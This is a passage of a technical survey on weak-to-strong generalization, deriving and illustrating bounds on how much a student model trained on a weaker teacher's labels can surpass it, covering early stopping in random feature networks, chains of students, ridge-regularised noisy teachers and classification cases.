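The target is not quite the best feature for the student to have. Let the target be A and let the teacher predict 0.5A + 0.5B, so that L_T = 0.5. A student with only A predicts 0.5A and has an error of 0.25. The lowest error the theorem allows is 0.19, and a student can reach it with one feature proportional to 0.585A + 0.138B. Because this feature includes a little of B, which the teacher wrongly predicts, it matches the labels better and gets a larger weight. The student then recovers more of A, which reduces the error by more than the small amount of B increases it. But whoever designed such a feature would have to know both the target and the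 teacher's particular mistake.

A random feature model is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. In this model, the student has no features that single out its teacher's mistakes in this way. Oliveira and Paquette derive formulas that closely match simulated errors in such networks, and under those formulas the student's error is never below the full L_T². Their argument also separates the part of the teacher's error that a student can remove from the part it can't.

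Split the target into uncorrelated components, with p_j the share of its mean square in component j, so that the shares add up to 1. A teacher with limited width captures some components better than others. Let r_j be the fraction of component j that it misses on average. According to the formulas, the teacher's error is the weighted average of these fractions,

L_T = Σ p_j r_j.

Within each component, r_j² of this comes from understating the signal, and the remaining r_j(1 − r_j) comes from spurious patterns that vary with the teacher's random features. Stopping training early can remove the spurious patterns, but no stopping time restores the missing signal, so

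L_S ≥ Σ p_j r_j² ≥ (Σ p_j r_j)² = L_T².

The last inequality holds because the average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average. The two are equal only if the teacher misses the same fraction of every component that the target contains. If it misses half of everything, L_T is 0.5 and the student's error could in principle fall to 0.25. If instead it learns half of the target perfectly and the other half not at all, L_T is again 0.5 but the student's error is also at least 0.5. An equally accurate teacher can thus leave the student with nothing to gain, because its errors consist entirely of omissions. (Some networks do reach the quadratic limit, with the right target and stopping time.)

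The student understates the truth more because of its training rule than because it lacks information. When the teacher predicts 0.5A + 0.5B, the labels have a mean square of 0.5, and the student with only A understates the truth by the same factor. The two numbers match because E[t²] = E[tf\*] for every least-squares teacher. Someone who knew how the teacher was trained and the target's mean square could work out the factor from the labels, double the student's predictions and obtain A exactly. The theorem would not apply to the doubled predictions, because they would no longer be shrinkage-optimal for the labels. A single factor is not enough when the teacher understates different components by different amounts, and no factor can restore a component that the teacher missed.

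### Chains of students

A student that improves on its teacher might then teach a second student, which could teach a third. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess puzzles, using two students of intermediate size before the largest one. When the weak model taught each student directly, accuracy levelled off as the difference in size grew, but it kept rising when they used the intermediate students. They still judged that simple chains would not be enough on their own to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

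The proof for one student does not extend to a chain of students. It requires the teacher to be shrinkage-optimal for the target, but the first student, which teaches the second, is shrinkage-optimal only for its own teacher's labels. For example, if the teacher predicts 0.5A + 0.5B and the student has only B, the student predicts 0.5B. This is its best fit to the labels, but scaling its predictions down to zero would bring them closer to the target. The second student lies in a ball whose diameter runs from zero to the first student, and parts of this ball can lie outside the original one. Even if every link satisfied the theorem, applying it repeatedly would soon give a useless bound. Starting from L_T = 0.5, the lowest permitted error would be 0.19 after one student and 0.03 after two, and it would keep falling towards zero.

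Length, unlike error, does carry over. The condition E[f²] ≤ E[fg] implies ‖f‖² ≤ ‖f‖‖g‖, and hence ‖f‖ ≤ ‖g‖, so no student in the chain is longer than the one before it. The original teacher has a length of at most √(1 − L_T), and this therefore limits every later student too. The target has length 1, so the distance from any of these students to the target is at least 1 − √(1 − L_T). Squaring gives the bound that Medvedev and colleagues prove for chains of any length:

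L_S ≥ (1 − √(1 − L_T))² ≥ ¼L_T².

When the teacher's error L_T is 0.5, the lowest possible error for a chain of students is about 0.086, compared with 0.19 for a single student. When L_T is 0.99, the chain's lowest possible error is 0.81, so a chain can't make up for a very weak teacher either. These limits hold even if the students differ in their features and in how long they train.

This bound cannot be improved if the chain of students can be arbitrarily long. Viewed from zero, a teacher with L_T = 0.5 points 45 degrees away from the target. A student with a single feature projects the teacher's labels onto that feature's direction, which multiplies their length by the cosine of the angle between them. Many small turns therefore shorten the labels far less than one large turn. With the best choice of features, the lowest error is 0.191 for one student, 0.145 for a chain of two and 0.098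 for a chain of ten, and it approaches 0.086 as the chain grows. However, each student's feature must point slightly closer to the target than the one before, and choosing such features requires knowing where the target is.

Chains of identical students do not have this advantage. If all the students have the same fixed features and train by gradient flow from zero, each one keeps a share between 0 and 1 of every component in its labels. The product of these shares is also between 0 and 1, so the last student is shrinkage-optimal with respect to the original teacher, and the stricter single-student bound applies to the whole chain.

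Repeated training of this kind was already known as self-distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions of another model with the same architecture. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) showed in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* that each round further restricts the set of basic functions from which the model can build its solution. A few rounds can reduce overfitting, but more rounds eventually cause underfitting. The same happens in the running example, where the first teacher predicts 0.9A + 0.3B, if each student keeps 99% of the A part of its labels and 50% of the B part. The error falls from 0.100 to 0.034, 0.020 and 0.017 over the first three rounds because B disappears quickly. It rises from the fourth round on and is 0.45 after 100 rounds, because by then most of A has gone too.

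### The assumptions behind the limit

The theorem makes no assumption about the number of parameters, the type of features or the distribution of inputs, but it does require three conditions.

The bound applies to squared error, which counts a prediction with the right sign but the wrong size as an error. If the task is only to decide whether A is positive or negative, a student that predicts 0.5A is always right. With class labels, the student can therefore improve on the teacher by much more, although it can also fail to improve at all.

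The limit assumes a shrinkage-optimal teacher, meaning one that does not overstate the target overall. In Li and Cai's example of a student that halves its labels, the teacher breaks this condition by predicting twice the true value. A teacher trained on a small, noisy sample can also break it, because it may fit its own training labels well but predict values that are much too large on new inputs. For example, if the target is A and the teacher predicts A + 2B, the teacher's squared error is 4, but a student with only A learns the target perfectly. Wu and colleagues study teachers trained on limited, noisy data and find cases in which the student's error shrinks as the data grow while the teacher's does not.

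The limit assumes that the student starts from zero. Early stopping leaves the student between its starting point and its labels, so a student that starts from zero understates the labels. A student that starts from a function that already predicts the target well can stay close to the target. If it starts exactly at the target and never trains, its error is zero whatever its teacher's error. Li and Cai note that a nonzero start adds an offset that their identities do not cover. Whether the limit applies depends on the student's starting predictions, not on where its features came from. A developer who freezes a pretrained model's internal representation and trains a new final layer from zero is still subject to the limit, but one who fine-tunes a model that can already do part of the task may not be.

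## How early stopping lets a student reach the quadratic limit

The quadratic limit caps a student's gain but does not show that a student can reach it. A student whose only feature is the target would come close, but building one requires already knowing the target. Medvedev and colleagues proved that random features are enough if the student is much wider than its teacher and stops training at the right time. A small teacher's errors are spread thinly over thousands of directions, which a wide student learns slowly. If the target lies in directions that the student learns quickly, the student can learn the target and stop before it copies most of the errors.

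### How a small teacher scatters its error

The simplest case is a linear random feature model. Each hidden unit outputs a randomly weighted sum of the input coordinates, and training adjusts only the weights that combine the units' outputs. The teacher has few units but trains on unlimited data with true labels.

Suppose the target is a single coordinate A with variance 1. The input also has 10,000 irrelevant coordinates, each with variance 1/300, and the teacher has 300 units. These numbers follow one of the constructions that Medvedev and colleagues analyse. No unit outputs A alone, so the teacher has to assemble it from mixtures:

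1. Multiply each unit's output by that unit's own weight on A, add up the results and divide by 300. The contributions from A all have the same sign, and together they make roughly A.
2. The irrelevant coordinates enter with random signs and mostly cancel. Each still keeps a small random weight, with a mean square of 1/300. Over 10,000 coordinates of variance 1/300, the leftover has a mean square of 10,000 × 1/300 × 1/300 ≈ 0.11.
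3. Because of this leftover, the prediction fits the target better when scaled down. Least squares multiplies it by 1/(1 + 0.11) = 0.9.

The result is about 0.9A + 0.3B, where B is the leftover rescaled to mean square 1. This is the same as the teacher in the running example, with L_T = 0.10, except that B is now a random combination of 10,000 coordinates instead of a single feature. The student can represent all of them, so limited capacity won't filter B out.

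The teacher adds B because it has too few units to cancel the irrelevant coordinates, and it understates A because doing so reduces the error from B. A student that removed all of the scattered error B would be left with only the understatement of A, an error of L_T².

### Stopping between two speeds

A very wide student has so many random mixtures that it can learn each coordinate separately, at a speed equal to that coordinate's variance. Under gradient flow, it learns a component at a rate proportional to how much of that component it still has to learn. If the teacher's labels are a sum of uncorrelated components c_k e_k(x), the student's prediction at time t is

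Σ (1 − e^(−λ_k t)) c_k e_k(x),

where λ_k is the speed for component k. In the example, the speed is 1 for A and 1/300 for every coordinate in B, so the student's error is

L_S = (1 − 0.9(1 − e^(−t)))² + 0.09(1 − e^(−t/300))².

The first term falls as the student learns A, and the second rises as it copies B.

| Time t | Share of A learned | Share of B learned | L_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.3% | 0.186 |
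| 3 | 95% | 1% | 0.021 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 3% | 0.0101 |
| 100 | 100% | 28% | 0.017 |
| 300 | 100% | 63% | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 96% | 0.094 |
| no stopping | 100% | 100% | 0.100 |

The student's lowest error is 0.0101, barely above L_T² = 0.01. Stopping anywhere between t = 5 and t = 40 keeps the error below 0.0115, so the timing does not have to be precise. The difference in how fast the student learns A and B matters much more. If it learned B only three times more slowly than A, its lowest error from the same labels would be 0.057.

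The teacher's labels alone are not enough to decide when to stop training, because the student's fit to them improves throughout, including during the long period after t = 10 when its true error rises tenfold. Choosing the stopping time requires some true labels or some knowledge of which directions contain the target.

Medvedev and colleagues extend this reasoning to any teacher that has the best possible output weights for its features, random or not. Their upper bound on the student's error has three parts: the teacher's error in the fast directions, the portion of its error in the slow directions that the student has already copied, and the portion of the target that the student has not yet learned. When the student learns the fast directions much faster than the slow ones, the last two parts are small at the same time. The hard part of the proof is showing that little of the teacher's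 error lies in the fast directions. For random features, they prove that this share tends to zero as the teacher gets wider.

### Exponents for linear and ReLU networks

For linear networks, the student can provably reach the limiting exponent of 2. The target depends on k coordinates with variance 1, and the other d − k coordinates each have variance (d − k)^(−2/3). If the teacher has (d − k)^(2/3) units and the student's training stops at a suitable time, then with probability at least 0.99 the student's error is at most of order k·L_T², up to logarithmic factors.

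Medvedev and colleagues simulated this case with k = 1 and teachers of 128 to 4,096 units, using the formula above for an infinitely wide student. The best fit to the results was L_S = 1.12·L_T^2.03, for teacher errors between about 0.02 and 0.09. At L_T = 0.05, the fit gives a student error of 0.0026, compared with 0.0025 for the exact square.

Both errors in this construction tend to zero as the networks grow. A second theorem covers increasingly hard tasks, where the number of irrelevant coordinates grows with the teacher, so that L_T stays near a fixed value. The theorem guarantees L_S ≤ 100·L_T², which improves on the teacher only if L_T is below 0.01. In the worked example, which belongs to this family, L_T is 0.10, so the bound is 1, no better than the error of always predicting zero. The student's actual error in the example is close to L_T².

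ReLU networks are closer to those used in practice. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, a wide student separately learns components called spherical harmonics, which are patterns on the sphere sorted by degree. Degree one is linear, degree two is quadratic, and higher degrees vary more rapidly. The learning speed for degree k scales as d^(−(k+1)), so in 100 dimensions a degree-four pattern takes roughly 10,000 times as long to learn as a degree-two pattern.

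For these networks, Medvedev and colleagues proved an exponent of 1.49 in two steps. The target is a polynomial of degree at most k with only even-degree terms, optionally plus a linear function, and the teacher has M units, with M at least of order d^(2k). First, they showed that L_S/L_T falls at least as fast as 1/√M, up to logarithmic factors. Second, they showed that in more than 200 dimensions the teacher's error L_T cannot fall faster than about M^(−1.02). This means 1/√M is at most of order L_T^0.49, so L_S is at most of order L_T^1.49. The second step assumes Gaussian universality, which the later work on ReLU networks also needs.

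They expected the true exponent to be higher, and their simulations support this. With a linear target in 32 dimensions, a student of 16,384 units and teachers of 16 to 256 units, the fitted relation between student error L_S and teacher error L_T was L_S = 1.18·L_T^1.85. By this fit, a teacher error of 0.1 gives a student error of 0.017, but a teacher error of 0.8 gives a student error of 0.78, which is hardly better. The fitted exponent was 1.90 in 64 dimensions but only 1.55 in 16, where they suspect the student was too small.

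These fits use the stopping time with the lowest true error for each teacher, so they describe what is possible with ideal timing. When Medvedev and colleagues let training run to convergence, the student reproduced its teacher and the entire gain disappeared.

### Bias and variance during training

Oliveira and Paquette replace the upper bounds with formulas for the error at every stopping time. As before, p_j is the share of the target's mean square in component j, and r_j is the fraction of that component that the teacher misses on average. The formulas give

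r_j = ν/(λ_j + ν),

where λ_j is again the student's learning speed. The number ν is set so that the captured fractions, 1 − r_j, add up to the teacher's number of units. A teacher with m units thus captures roughly the m fastest components, and ν marks the edge of its capacity.

The student's error at time t is the sum of two terms:

- bias: Σ p_j (r_j + (1 − r_j)e^(−λ_j t))²
- variance: H(t) × Σ p_j r_j(1 − r_j)

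The bias is the error that would remain after averaging students trained by many random teachers. It falls from 1 to Σ p_j r_j² during training as the student learns the signal. The variance comes from the particular random units in one teacher. The factor H(t) rises from 0 to 1 as the student copies the spurious patterns these units create, mostly in components near the edge of the teacher's capacity. After unlimited training, the two terms add up to the teacher's error, Σ p_j r_j. A good stopping time comes after the bias has fallen and before the variance has risen.

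If the target consists of a single harmonic degree k₀, the ReLU student can reach the quadratic limit. A teacher with m = d^α units, where α is greater than k₀, has error L_T of order d^(−(α − k₀)). Oliveira and Paquette prove that stopping training at time T = log(m/L_T)/λ, where λ is the learning speed for degree k₀, gives a student error of order L_T², with a constant factor that stays bounded as the dimension d grows.

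The teacher needs somewhat more than d^k₀ units for this, whereas the earlier proof required d^(2k₀). For a quadratic target in 100 dimensions, that means about ten thousand units instead of a hundred million. Where both analyses apply, the lower exponent in the earlier work therefore comes from its proof rather than from the networks. However, the earlier theorem also covers networks whose width grows while the dimension stays fixed.

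These results depend on the Gaussian universality assumption. The derivation treats the components of the random units as Gaussian, which they are not for ReLU units on a sphere. Oliveira and Paquette assume that, for both teacher and student, the ratio of the real error to the error from the formulas tends to 1 as the dimension grows. This is plausible because each unit combines many nearly independent random quantities, and other researchers have proved similar statements for networks trained in a single stage. No one has yet proved it for the two-stage process of teacher and student.

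Their simulations agree closely with the formulas. With a degree-two target, d³ teacher units and stopping at T, the predicted student error was 15% below the simulated average in 8 dimensions, 4% below in 16 and 1% below in 28. In 28 dimensions, where the teacher had 21,952 units, the average student error was 1.067 times the square of the average teacher error, compared with 1.066 from the formulas.

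The choice of activation function matters little, as long as the network can represent the target's degree. The same quadratic result holds for tanh units if the target has an odd degree. If the degree is even, tanh units have no component along the target, so both teacher and student predict zero and have an error of 1 at all times.

The table shows how the stopping time affects the exponent for a degree-two target and a teacher with d⁵ units, whose error is of order d⁻³.

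| Highest degree learned before stopping | Order of L_S | In terms of L_T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no useful learning |
| 2 | d⁻⁶ | L_T² |
| 4 | d⁻⁵ | L_T^(5/3) |
| 6 | d⁻³ | L_T |

A student that trains too long first loses part of the quadratic gain and then all of it. Stopping too early is worse, because the student has not learned the target at all.

### Targets that no single stopping time suits

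A realistic target has components of several degrees, which the student learns at different times. Oliveira and Paquette prove that the gain can still be large if the teacher has enough capacity for every component. In that case, L_S/L_T falls as a power of d if training stops at any point after the student has learned the target's highest-degree component and before it reaches the limit of the teacher's capacity. But the gain may not be quadratic, and if one component is beyond the teacher's capacity, the gain may be at most a constant factor. Oliveira and Paquette give an example of each failure, both with a target that is almost entirely of degree two but has a weak component of degree four.

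In the first example, the teacher has d³ units, which is enough to learn the target's degree-two component but not its degree-four component. The degree-four component makes up a share c/d of the target's mean square, for some constant c. The teacher learns the degree-two component with an error of order 1/d and misses nearly all of the degree-four component, which adds another error of order 1/d. Its total error therefore tends to zero as the dimension d grows.

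Early stopping removes almost all of the error in the main component but none of the error in the weak component, which is practically absent from the labels. Even with the best stopping time, the student's error is therefore still of order 1/d. For example, suppose that 99% of the target's mean square is in the main component and 1% in the weak one, and that the teacher misses 1% of the main component and all of the weak one. The teacher's error is 0.0099 + 0.01 = 0.0199. The student's error cannot fall below 0.0099 × 0.01 + 0.01 ≈ 0.0101, which is about half the teacher's error but far above its square, 0.0004.

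A student can remove the part of its teacher's error that lies in irrelevant directions, but it cannot recover what the teacher could not represent. When the teacher's error is low, we cannot tell from that alone which kind of error remains.

The second example shows that a teacher with enough capacity for every component can still fall short of a quadratic gain. The teacher now has d⁵ units, and the degree-four component has a share w of order d⁻⁵. Either component on its own would allow a quadratic gain. Together they put the student in a bind:

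1. The teacher's error is of order d⁻³, nearly all of it scatter that arises while fitting the main component.
2. About 1/d² of that scatter consists of degree-four patterns. Call its mean square A, which is of order d⁻⁵.
3. The student learns all degree-four patterns at the same speed λ, whether they belong to the target or to the scatter. At time t it still lacks a fraction e^(−λt) of the weak component and has copied a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the scatter.

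Leaving out all other errors, this gives

L_S ≥ w·e^(−2λt) + A(1 − e^(−λt))².

The first term stays large if the student stops too early, and the second grows large if it stops too late. The minimum of their sum is wA/(w + A), which is again of order d⁻⁵. If w and A are equal, the student does best to stop halfway, when it has learned half of the weak component and copied half of the degree-four scatter. Oliveira and Paquette also show that the student can reach an error of this order, so the lowest possible error is of order d⁻⁵, or L_T^(5/3).

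The student still improves greatly on the teacher. Ignoring constants, in 100 dimensions the teacher's error would be 10⁻⁶ and the student's 10⁻¹⁰, which is a hundred times the square of the teacher's error, 10⁻¹². The exponent 5/3 is specific to this teacher width. With d^4.5 units and a weak component of matching size, the same calculation gives 1.4.

### Early stopping outside this model

The same filtering occurs in ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each example instead of following a smooth flow. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu and colleagues analyse a student that sees each teacher-labelled example once. The number and size of the steps determine which directions the student has time to learn, and it inherits the teacher's noise only in those directions, so a limited training run has the same effect as early stopping. Other limits can also act as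 filters. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove that a fully trained student can beat its teacher when its width or its supply of labels is limited.

Random feature models fix their features in advance, whereas practical networks learn them. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student that learns its own features on a two-class task. Each input contains noise and two signals, which can be easy or hard. The teacher is a linear network that can use only the easy signals, so it does no better than chance on inputs with only hard signals. The student is a ReLU network that can use both kinds.

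With abundant data, the student passes through a stage in training when it gives the true answer on every training example, including those the teacher labelled wrongly. Oh and colleagues prove that its error on new inputs is close to zero at that stage. The teacher correctly labels most inputs that contain an easy signal, and the student learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both.

In their simulation, 30% of inputs had only hard signals and the teacher was right 85.1% of the time. A student with 20,000 teacher-labelled examples became almost perfectly accurate early in training and then got worse. Across such experiments, accuracy often fell back to the teacher's level or below. Oh and colleagues have not proved this later decline, but they suggest that once the student fits the correctly labelled examples well, most of the remaining influence on training comes from the wrongly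 labelled ones, and fitting those makes the student unlearn the hard signals.

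## Limited data and noisy teachers

Medvedev and colleagues, and Oliveira and Paquette, analyse teachers that err only because they are small. Most real teachers also learn from a limited sample with some wrong labels, and they pick up part of that noise. The error of a student trained by such a teacher can fall below the quadratic limit, and it can keep falling with more data even when the teacher's doesn't.

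If the teacher's training labels are the target plus random noise, its error consists of variance, which the noise causes, and bias, which would remain if the labels were clean. A model that fits too many patterns for the size of its sample has high variance, and one that fits too few has high bias. Ridge regularisation adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the model's squared weights to the total squared error on the training examples. Increasing λ shrinks the weights, which lowers variance and raises bias.

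Moniri and Hassani derive the errors of a teacher and a student that both use ridge regression on the same features, with every feature equally important. One of their set-ups has 500 features and 2,000 training examples, and the target and the noise each have a mean square of 1. Their formula gives a teacher error of 0.333 with no ridge penalty and 0.236 with the best penalty.

### Why a noisy teacher escapes the quadratic limit

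Without a penalty, this teacher's predictions are t = f\* + e, where e is noise with a mean square of 0.333 that is uncorrelated with the target. The quadratic limit requires the teacher to be shrinkage-optimal for the target, which means E[t²] ≤ E[tf\*]. Here E[t²] is 1.333 and E[tf\*] is only 1, so the teacher's predictions are too large and the condition fails. Least squares makes the teacher shrinkage-optimal only for its training labels, which include the noise it fitted.

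If the student's only feature is the target, it drops e and has zero error. If a teacher with the same error of 0.333 were shrinkage-optimal for the target, no shrinkage-optimal student could have an error below 0.089.

The exception also holds for a less idealised student. Suppose the target uses only 50 of the 500 features, and the student has just those 50 and unlimited labels. The noise is spread evenly over the features, so the student inherits a tenth of it and has an error of 0.033, still well below 0.089.

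Scaling the teacher's predictions down by a quarter reduces its error to 0.25, the lowest that scaling can achieve, which makes the teacher shrinkage-optimal. But the student whose only feature is the target now predicts 0.75f\*, so its error rises from zero to 0.0625, the square of 0.25. The student doesn't benefit from the reduced noise because it would have removed that noise anyway.

### Correcting a teacher's regularisation

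In the first model of Moniri and Hassani, the student has all 500 features, so it cannot filter any out and can only shrink the teacher's predictions. With unlimited labels, a ridge penalty multiplies all these predictions by the same factor, and the best factor is 0.75. The student's error is then 0.25, better than the teacher's 0.333 but worse than the 0.236 the teacher would have reached with the right penalty.

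They prove that a student of this kind can never beat a teacher whose penalty is at or above the best value. If the teacher's penalty is too small, a student with more labels than features can always beat the teacher by making its own penalty small enough. A student with fewer labels than features loses some of the teacher's information. It beats the teacher only within a limited range of penalties, and in some settings no penalty works.

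In their second model, the student can beat even a teacher with the best penalty. The student's penalty applies to every direction except one, which the student might have learned from earlier tasks. How much this helps depends on the correlation between that direction and the target. For the teacher with an error of 0.236 and a student with unlimited labels, their formula gives a student error of 0.17 at a correlation of 0.89 and 0.09 at 0.98. At a correlation of 1, the student's error can fall to 0.056, exactly 0.236². The quadratic limit applies again because a teacher with the best penalty no longer overstates the target.

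### When the student's error falls faster with more data

These examples have a fixed sample size. Wu and colleagues instead study how fast the two errors fall as the teacher's sample grows. If an error falls in proportion to n^(−q), where n is the number of true examples, then q is its error exponent. They compare these exponents with that of the minimax rate, the fastest rate a method can guarantee for every target in a given class.

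Both models are random feature models trained with a ridge penalty. The features split into components, ordered from strong to weak, and component k has variance k^(−α). The target's mean square in component k falls as k^(−(1+2αr)), so a larger r means an easier target with less of it in the weak components. Constant factors aside, a very wide model that effectively fits the first M components has

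- variance of M/n, because each component it fits adds about the same amount of noise
- bias of M^(−2αr), because it misses the part of the target beyond component M (for r up to 1).

The penalty determines M. The two parts balance at M = n^(1/(1+2αr)), which gives an error of n^(−2αr/(1+2αr)). This is the best achievable rate when r is at most 1. When r is above 1, the target is easier, but ridge regression cannot take full advantage of that, so both teacher and student fall short of the best achievable rate.

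With α = 2 and r = 1/2, the bias is 1/M² and the best rate is n^(−2/3). The table gives the orders of magnitude for n = 1,000. The student trains on 1,000 fresh inputs labeled by the teacher.

| Model | Penalty λ | Components fitted | Bias | Variance | Error as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the best penalty | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | n^(−2/3) |
| Teacher with a small penalty | 0.1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | n^(−1/3) |
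| Teacher with a tiny penalty | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 1 | does not fall |
| Student of either of the last two | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | n^(−2/3) |

The teachers with too small a penalty learn the important components well, but they also fit noise in many unimportant ones. The student fits only the first ten components, so it inherits only the noise in those. With a million examples, the teacher with the small penalty would have an error of about 0.01 and its student about 0.0001. The teacher with the tiny penalty would not improve, but its student would also reach 0.0001.

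Wu and colleagues prove that a student can always improve on the exponent of a teacher whose error is mostly variance, given a suitable width, penalty and number of labels. The settings need not be exact. For the teacher with the small penalty, trained on n examples, the exponent improves if the student's number of components grows faster than n^(1/6) and more slowly than n^(2/3). With a million examples, the range is about 10 to 10,000 components, and the best number is about 100. This student needs only about n^(2/3) labels to reach the best rate, fewer than the n examples used to train the teacher.

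The power relating the student's error to the teacher's depends on the teacher's penalty. With the small penalty, the student's error is the square of the teacher's. A teacher with a somewhat smaller penalty might have an error of n^(−0.2), and its student could still reach n^(−2/3), which is the teacher's error to the power 3.3. With the tiny penalty, no power relates the two errors, because only one of them falls.

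A student cannot improve the exponent of a teacher that already has the best settings, because the highest exponent the student can reach is the same as the teacher's. This must be true when the teacher's rate is also the best achievable from n noisy true labels. The teacher and student together are one method of learning from those labels, so the pair cannot beat that rate, and the student can only correct a poor use of the labels.

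These exponents come from formulas that approximate the teacher's and student's errors. A proof shows that the student's formula is accurate in some settings with slow rates, including ones where the teacher's error does not fall and the student's falls at the best rate. The proof does not cover the example in the table, but in simulations with 20,000 components, the errors matched the formulas closely. In those simulations, one teacher's error stayed flat while its student reached the best rate, and no student improved on the rate of a teacher with the best penalty.

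### No better exponent than true labels give

The earlier *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) found that a teacher's labels can reduce a student's error but cannot improve its exponent. This appears to contradict Wu and colleagues' result because the two papers use different baselines. Ildiz and colleagues compare the student with the same model trained on an equal number of true labels, while Wu and colleagues compare it with the teacher. A badly tuned teacher can have an arbitrarily poor exponent, so it is much easier to beat.

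In the analysis by Ildiz and colleagues, the student is trained without a penalty and has fewer labels than features. Many sets of weights then fit the labels exactly, and training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. As a result, the student understates every component, especially the weak ones, and the weak components add error to its estimates of the strong ones. The ideal teacher for such a student therefore gives labels that overstate the strong components and understate the weak ones. If the variance of the kth component falls as 1/k² and the student has n labels, the ideal teacher overstates roughly the first 0.64n components. A teacher that can only keep or drop each component should keep about the first 0.99n.

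Such labels train the student better than true labels do. But even this ideal teacher, whose design requires knowing the target, doesn't change the exponent in the student's error rate. If the target's mean square in component k falls as k^(−1.5), the student's error falls as n^(−0.5) with either kind of label. Once the student has more labels than features, no teacher's labels are better than true ones.

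Ordinary teachers don't provide the useful distortion. When Ildiz and colleagues trained a large pretrained image network, ResNet-50, on labels from each of three small networks, it beat its teacher every time but never did as well as the same network trained on true labels.

### Too few labels and too many

In the results so far, the student had a different penalty or different features from its teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi remove both differences. Their teacher and student use the same p features and no penalty, and each takes the smallest weights that fit its labels exactly. The teacher learns from n noisy examples, with n less than p, and the student learns from m of the teacher's labels, so only the number of labels can give the student an advantage.

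If m is at least p, the labels determine all the student's weights, and the student copies the teacher exactly. Fewer labels determine the weights in only m directions, and the student sets the components in all other directions to zero. The student is more likely to keep what the teacher learned about high-variance features, which carry more of the signal. It loses too much of that signal if it has too few labels, and keeps nearly all of the teacher's noise if it has too many.

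The table gives the thresholds for p = 400 and n = 200. The variance of feature k falls as k^(−α), and the target's weights are random, with the same average size for every feature.

| α | Noise variance | Student wins, by formula | Student wins, in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 16 to 399 labels | 18 to 399 labels |
| 1.8 | 2 | any number below 400 | any number below 400 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 34 to 399 labels | 39 to 399 labels |
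| 2.2 | 2 | 1 to 3, or 29 to 399 labels | 1 or 2, or 30 to 399 labels |

The range of label counts at which the student beats the teacher can therefore split in two. When the noise is strong, the teacher's errors in a few high-variance directions can be so large that a student with one or two labels wins because it learns almost nothing. With slightly more labels, the student copies those errors and loses, and it wins again only once it has learned enough of the signal to compensate.

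For very large p, the lower threshold depends on α. If α is between 1 and 2 and the noise is weak, the threshold is a fixed number of labels, proportional to (1/σ²)^(1/(α−1)), where σ² is the noise variance. At α = 1.8, halving the noise variance multiplies the threshold by about 2.4. The student needs more labels when the teacher is less noisy because it gains less by removing the noise. If α is between 2 and about 2.4, the threshold is instead a fraction of p, about 8% at α = 2.2 when the teacher has p/2 examples. With weak noise, no fixed number of labels is then enough as p grows.

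Zeinalpour and Najafi also study a student with more random features than its teacher, whose only flaw is its small size. In one of their examples, the input has 400 coordinates, the target uses 20 of them, the teacher has 16 features and the student has 320. By their formulas, the student beats the teacher when trained on 45 to 143 labels, or on 649 or more. In the lower range, the shortage of labels filters the teacher's errors, so adding too many labels removes the benefit. In the upper range, the student's limited number of features filters them instead, and more labels only make its fit more precise. Between the two ranges the student does worse than the teacher, especially near 320 labels, where it has as many labels as features and small irregularities in the sample produce huge weights.

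### Restraint and size

A student that surpasses its teacher is often the more restrained of the two models. In Moniri and Hassani's first model, the student shrinks predictions that its teacher shrank too little. In the model of Wu and colleagues, the student can achieve a better exponent only by fitting fewer components than its teacher. If the student has practically unlimited labels, the ridge penalty no longer restrains it, so it must have fewer features than its teacher, even though it is supposed to be the strong model.

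Wu and colleagues show that giving the student more features than the teacher and a larger penalty can help when the teacher's error is mostly bias from having few features. For example, suppose α = 2, r = 1 and the true labels have no noise. A teacher with n^0.4 features that fits n^0.3 components has an error of order n^(−0.7). A student with n features and n labels that fits only n^0.2 components has an error of order n^(−0.8). The student's extra features let it represent each component more accurately, and its larger penalty keeps it from copying the errors that the teacher's few features spread over weaker components. This works only if the student has more features than the teacher and r is above 1/2.

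In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu and colleagues, a different group, reach a related conclusion for students whose training stops at the best time. They assume that both models can represent the target fully and that the target lies in the first k directions of the student's features, ordered by variance. If the variance of direction j falls as 1/j² for both models, the teacher's error falls as N^(−0.5), where N is the number of true examples. Their upper bound on the student's error falls as N^(−0.9) and is proportional to k^0.8, up to logarithmic factors. A student that needs a tenth as many directions to represent the target has a bound about one-sixth as large.

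Greater capacity alone makes this bound worse. A student whose variances fall more slowly, say as j^(−1.1), can learn more directions from the same data, including some that contain only the teacher's noise. With the same teacher and k, its bound falls as N^(−0.84) instead of N^(−0.9). Wu and colleagues therefore call a student strong for a particular task if its features concentrate that task in a few leading directions. They also measured this concentration in several pretrained image models, and the models that did better on the task needed fewer directions to keep 90% of their performance.

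## Class labels: from no possible gain to near-perfect students

The quadratic limit ties a student's squared error to its teacher's, but in classification scored by error rate, the teacher's error rate sets no comparable limit. Depending on the pattern of its wrong answers, a teacher that gets 40% of questions wrong can leave its student with no way to improve or train a student that is almost always right.

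### Two targets behind the same labels

Suppose the target in a yes-or-no task is either f₀ or f₁, two functions that disagree on a share 2η of the inputs. The teacher answers as f₀ does on half of those inputs and as f₁ does on the other half. On all other inputs, it gives the answer the two functions share. Its error rate is then η, whichever function is the target.

The labels are the same under both targets, so the trained student is the same too. On every disputed input, its answer is wrong under exactly one of the two targets, so its error rates under f₀ and f₁ add up to at least 2η, and at least one of them is η or more. This holds for students of any size, with any training rule and any number of labels, even if training uses the fact that the target is one of these two. Only a reason from outside the labels to favour one target can help.

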